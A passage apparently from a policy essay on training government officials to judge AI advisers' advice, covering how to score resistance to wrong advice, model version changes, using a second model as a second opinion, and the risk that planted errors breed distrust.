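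The score should show adoption of right advice and resistance to wrong advice separately, each divided into false alarms and false all-clears. One session is too short to grade a person, because an official who is right at first in 60% of the 40 cases would see only about 7 in which the model contradicts a right answer. Resisting the model in 4 of those 7 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 18% to 90%. An office could still use the results for feedback and combine them across people. Twenty officials would supply about 140 cases of this kind, enough to estimate the group's resistance to within roughly 8 percentage points.

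### Will officials practise enough?

Missile launch crews spend at least 16 hours a quarter in a simulator, while ministers and their senior advisers rarely drill at all. The Marines' course lasts 45 minutes and is taken once. The exercise could be fairly short. At five minutes a case, an official could do 40 cases in four 50-minute sessions. The physicians who used CORA worked through 16 questions in an estimated 20 to 30 minutes, although the clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues needed more than ten minutes for each complex case.

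Organisers could start with the staff who prepare assessments, since they use the tools most and their mistakes reach the officials above them. They could also add a few cases to crisis exercises that senior officials already attend. Neither step fully answers the objection, because years might pass between practice and a real crisis.

Planting errors in officials' daily work would give them more practice, but it would be as dangerous as planting simulated attacks on a live console. The exercise should run on a separate system and use fictional countries.

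### What happens when the model changes?

An officer can learn how a radar behaves when it stays in service for decades, but language models change much faster. The trial in Pakistan used ChatGPT-4o in the summer of 2025, and the later trial of accuracy ratings used ChatGPT-5.1. A lesson such as "this model usually agrees with me" may hold for one version but not the next, since misleading notes lowered GPT-4o's score by nearly 30 points but barely affected some newer models. The drop also depends on a model's settings. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with its extended reasoning switched off and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at its higher settings.

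A sensible method of checking can become unusable when models change. Yan and colleagues wanted physicians to inspect individual tool steps, but newer models hid them, so the team chose an older model.

Training should therefore emphasise checks that do not depend on the version, such as recording one's own answer before consulting the model and opening the original source. The organisation should measure reliability with a fixed set of test questions, rerun whenever the model changes, and report false alarms and false all-clears separately. It can also keep one version for crisis work until it has tested the next. Chanda and colleagues used an openly available model partly because a hospital could run it on its own computers and fix the version. The drawback is that in a crisis officials would have an older and perhaps weaker adviser, and one they do not use every day.

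### Is a second model a second opinion?

The Air Force Personnel Center presents its three models as a way to get "a first, second and third opinion". This helps if the models make different mistakes. If two models each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1 case in 100 and both right in 81, so about 1 in 82 of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If half of each model's errors come from misleading reports that cause both to err, about 1 in 17 of the answers they agree on will be wrong. A fault that affects satellite and radar together creates the same problem.

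Models can also share a bias in how they check. Liu and Gao had 11 configurations of models from four companies look for security flaws in computer code, using notes from an analysis program, some of which were fabricated. A false assurance that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. A false alarm that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. If this carries over to intelligence reports, a model that reviews another model's work would catch false alarms better than false all-clears, and officials who relied on it would be more likely to miss a real threat.

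Asking a model to verify each note separately, and then showing it which notes had failed, raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. Another model's gain was half as large and not statistically significant. Instructions to be sceptical did not reliably help. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times on the same model and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across the models, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%, but it could not remove a mistake that a model made consistently.

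A second model is still worth consulting if it works from the original reports rather than the first model's summary. Disagreement between the two models is more informative than agreement because it shows the official which claim to check.

### Will planted errors make officials distrust everything?

An official who has seen 12 wrong answers in an afternoon may decide that the adviser is useless. One early failure was enough to lower students' trust in the spacecraft aid. Early failures by a language model could likewise lead people to return to unaided judgement, which was worse than assisted judgement in both the CORA study and the trial by Everett and colleagues.

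The two measures would reveal this effect. Suppose that after training, the official in the earlier example resists wrong advice in 11 of 12 cases instead of 6, but adopts right advice in only 15 of 30 instead of 24. Resistance has risen from 50% to 92%, so the training would look very successful on a test that counted only planted errors. But the official has gained 5 correct answers and lost 9, and now gets 76 of the 100 cases right instead of 80.

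Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors would do. If most of the 9 lost answers were true warnings that the official now dismisses, the training has replaced overreaction with complacency. If each of the 5 gained answers prevented a reckless step, the trade may have been worthwhile. Instructors can reduce the risk of a poor trade by including cases where the model is right and the official's first answer is wrong, and by giving as much debriefing time to good advice the official rejected as to bad advice the official accepted.
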